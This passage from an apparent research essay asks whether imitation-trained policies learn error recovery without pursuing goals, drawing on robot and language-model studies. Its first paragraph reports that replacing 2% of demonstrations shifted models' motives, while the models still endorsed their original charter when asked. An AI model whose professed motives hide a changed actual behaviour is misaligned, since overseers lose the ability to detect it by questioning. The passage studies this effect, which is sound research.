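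The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with examples that favored the opposite motive. After this change, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose profit only 46% of the time. The charter models still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking them about their motives would not have revealed the change.

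Reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task also gave a different result from imitation. In a separate comparison, earlier training on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model was then trained on demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it was then trained with a reward and without written reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* likewise reports that the effects of training on such documents tend to disappear after reasoning training.

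These experiments concern preferences in language models, not recovery in robots, but they are relevant because many robot policies now start from pretrained models. Labels that guide a gripper back to a cup may not determine whether the policy learns to seek the cup, the cup's usual location or a familiar camera view. Earlier training may influence which of these it learns, and a few labels that distinguish between them could matter more than many that don't.

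### "Can be separated" and "is usually separated"

The argument's final step holds if "can be separated" means that a learner can acquire error correction without maximizing reward or pursuing an outcome. The kart example is enough to show that this is possible. DAgger and DART also support the narrower claim that a learner can acquire recovery without maximizing reward, regardless of how the finished policy works internally.

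Imitators that recover from mistakes can pursue outcomes, even when they are trained without a task reward. SAILOR recovers by searching over predicted results, and the route-finding networks show that even plain copying can produce a search for a destination.

It is harder to say whether models usually learn recovery without pursuing outcomes. Imitation is now often only the first stage of training. *What Broke & Why* recommends it as preparation for reinforcement learning, and *Agentic Proposing* (2026) first trains a model to imitate teacher runs that passed a verifier, then continues with reinforcement learning. Many deployed systems that correct their errors will therefore have trained on outcomes at some stage, even if they could have learned to recover without doing so.

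The robot experiments suggest that stored responses are common in policies that learn only by imitation when the demonstrations are few and the task never changes. The language-model results are more mixed. None of these studies examined policies before and after DAgger or DART training, so they don't show whether learning to recover makes an inferred aim more likely. A researcher could test this by giving a robot corrections for failed attempts to pick up the soup, then asking for the sauce. If the robot became better at retrying with the soup but still ignored the sauce, the corrections would have taught it to recover without teaching it to pursue the goal it was given.
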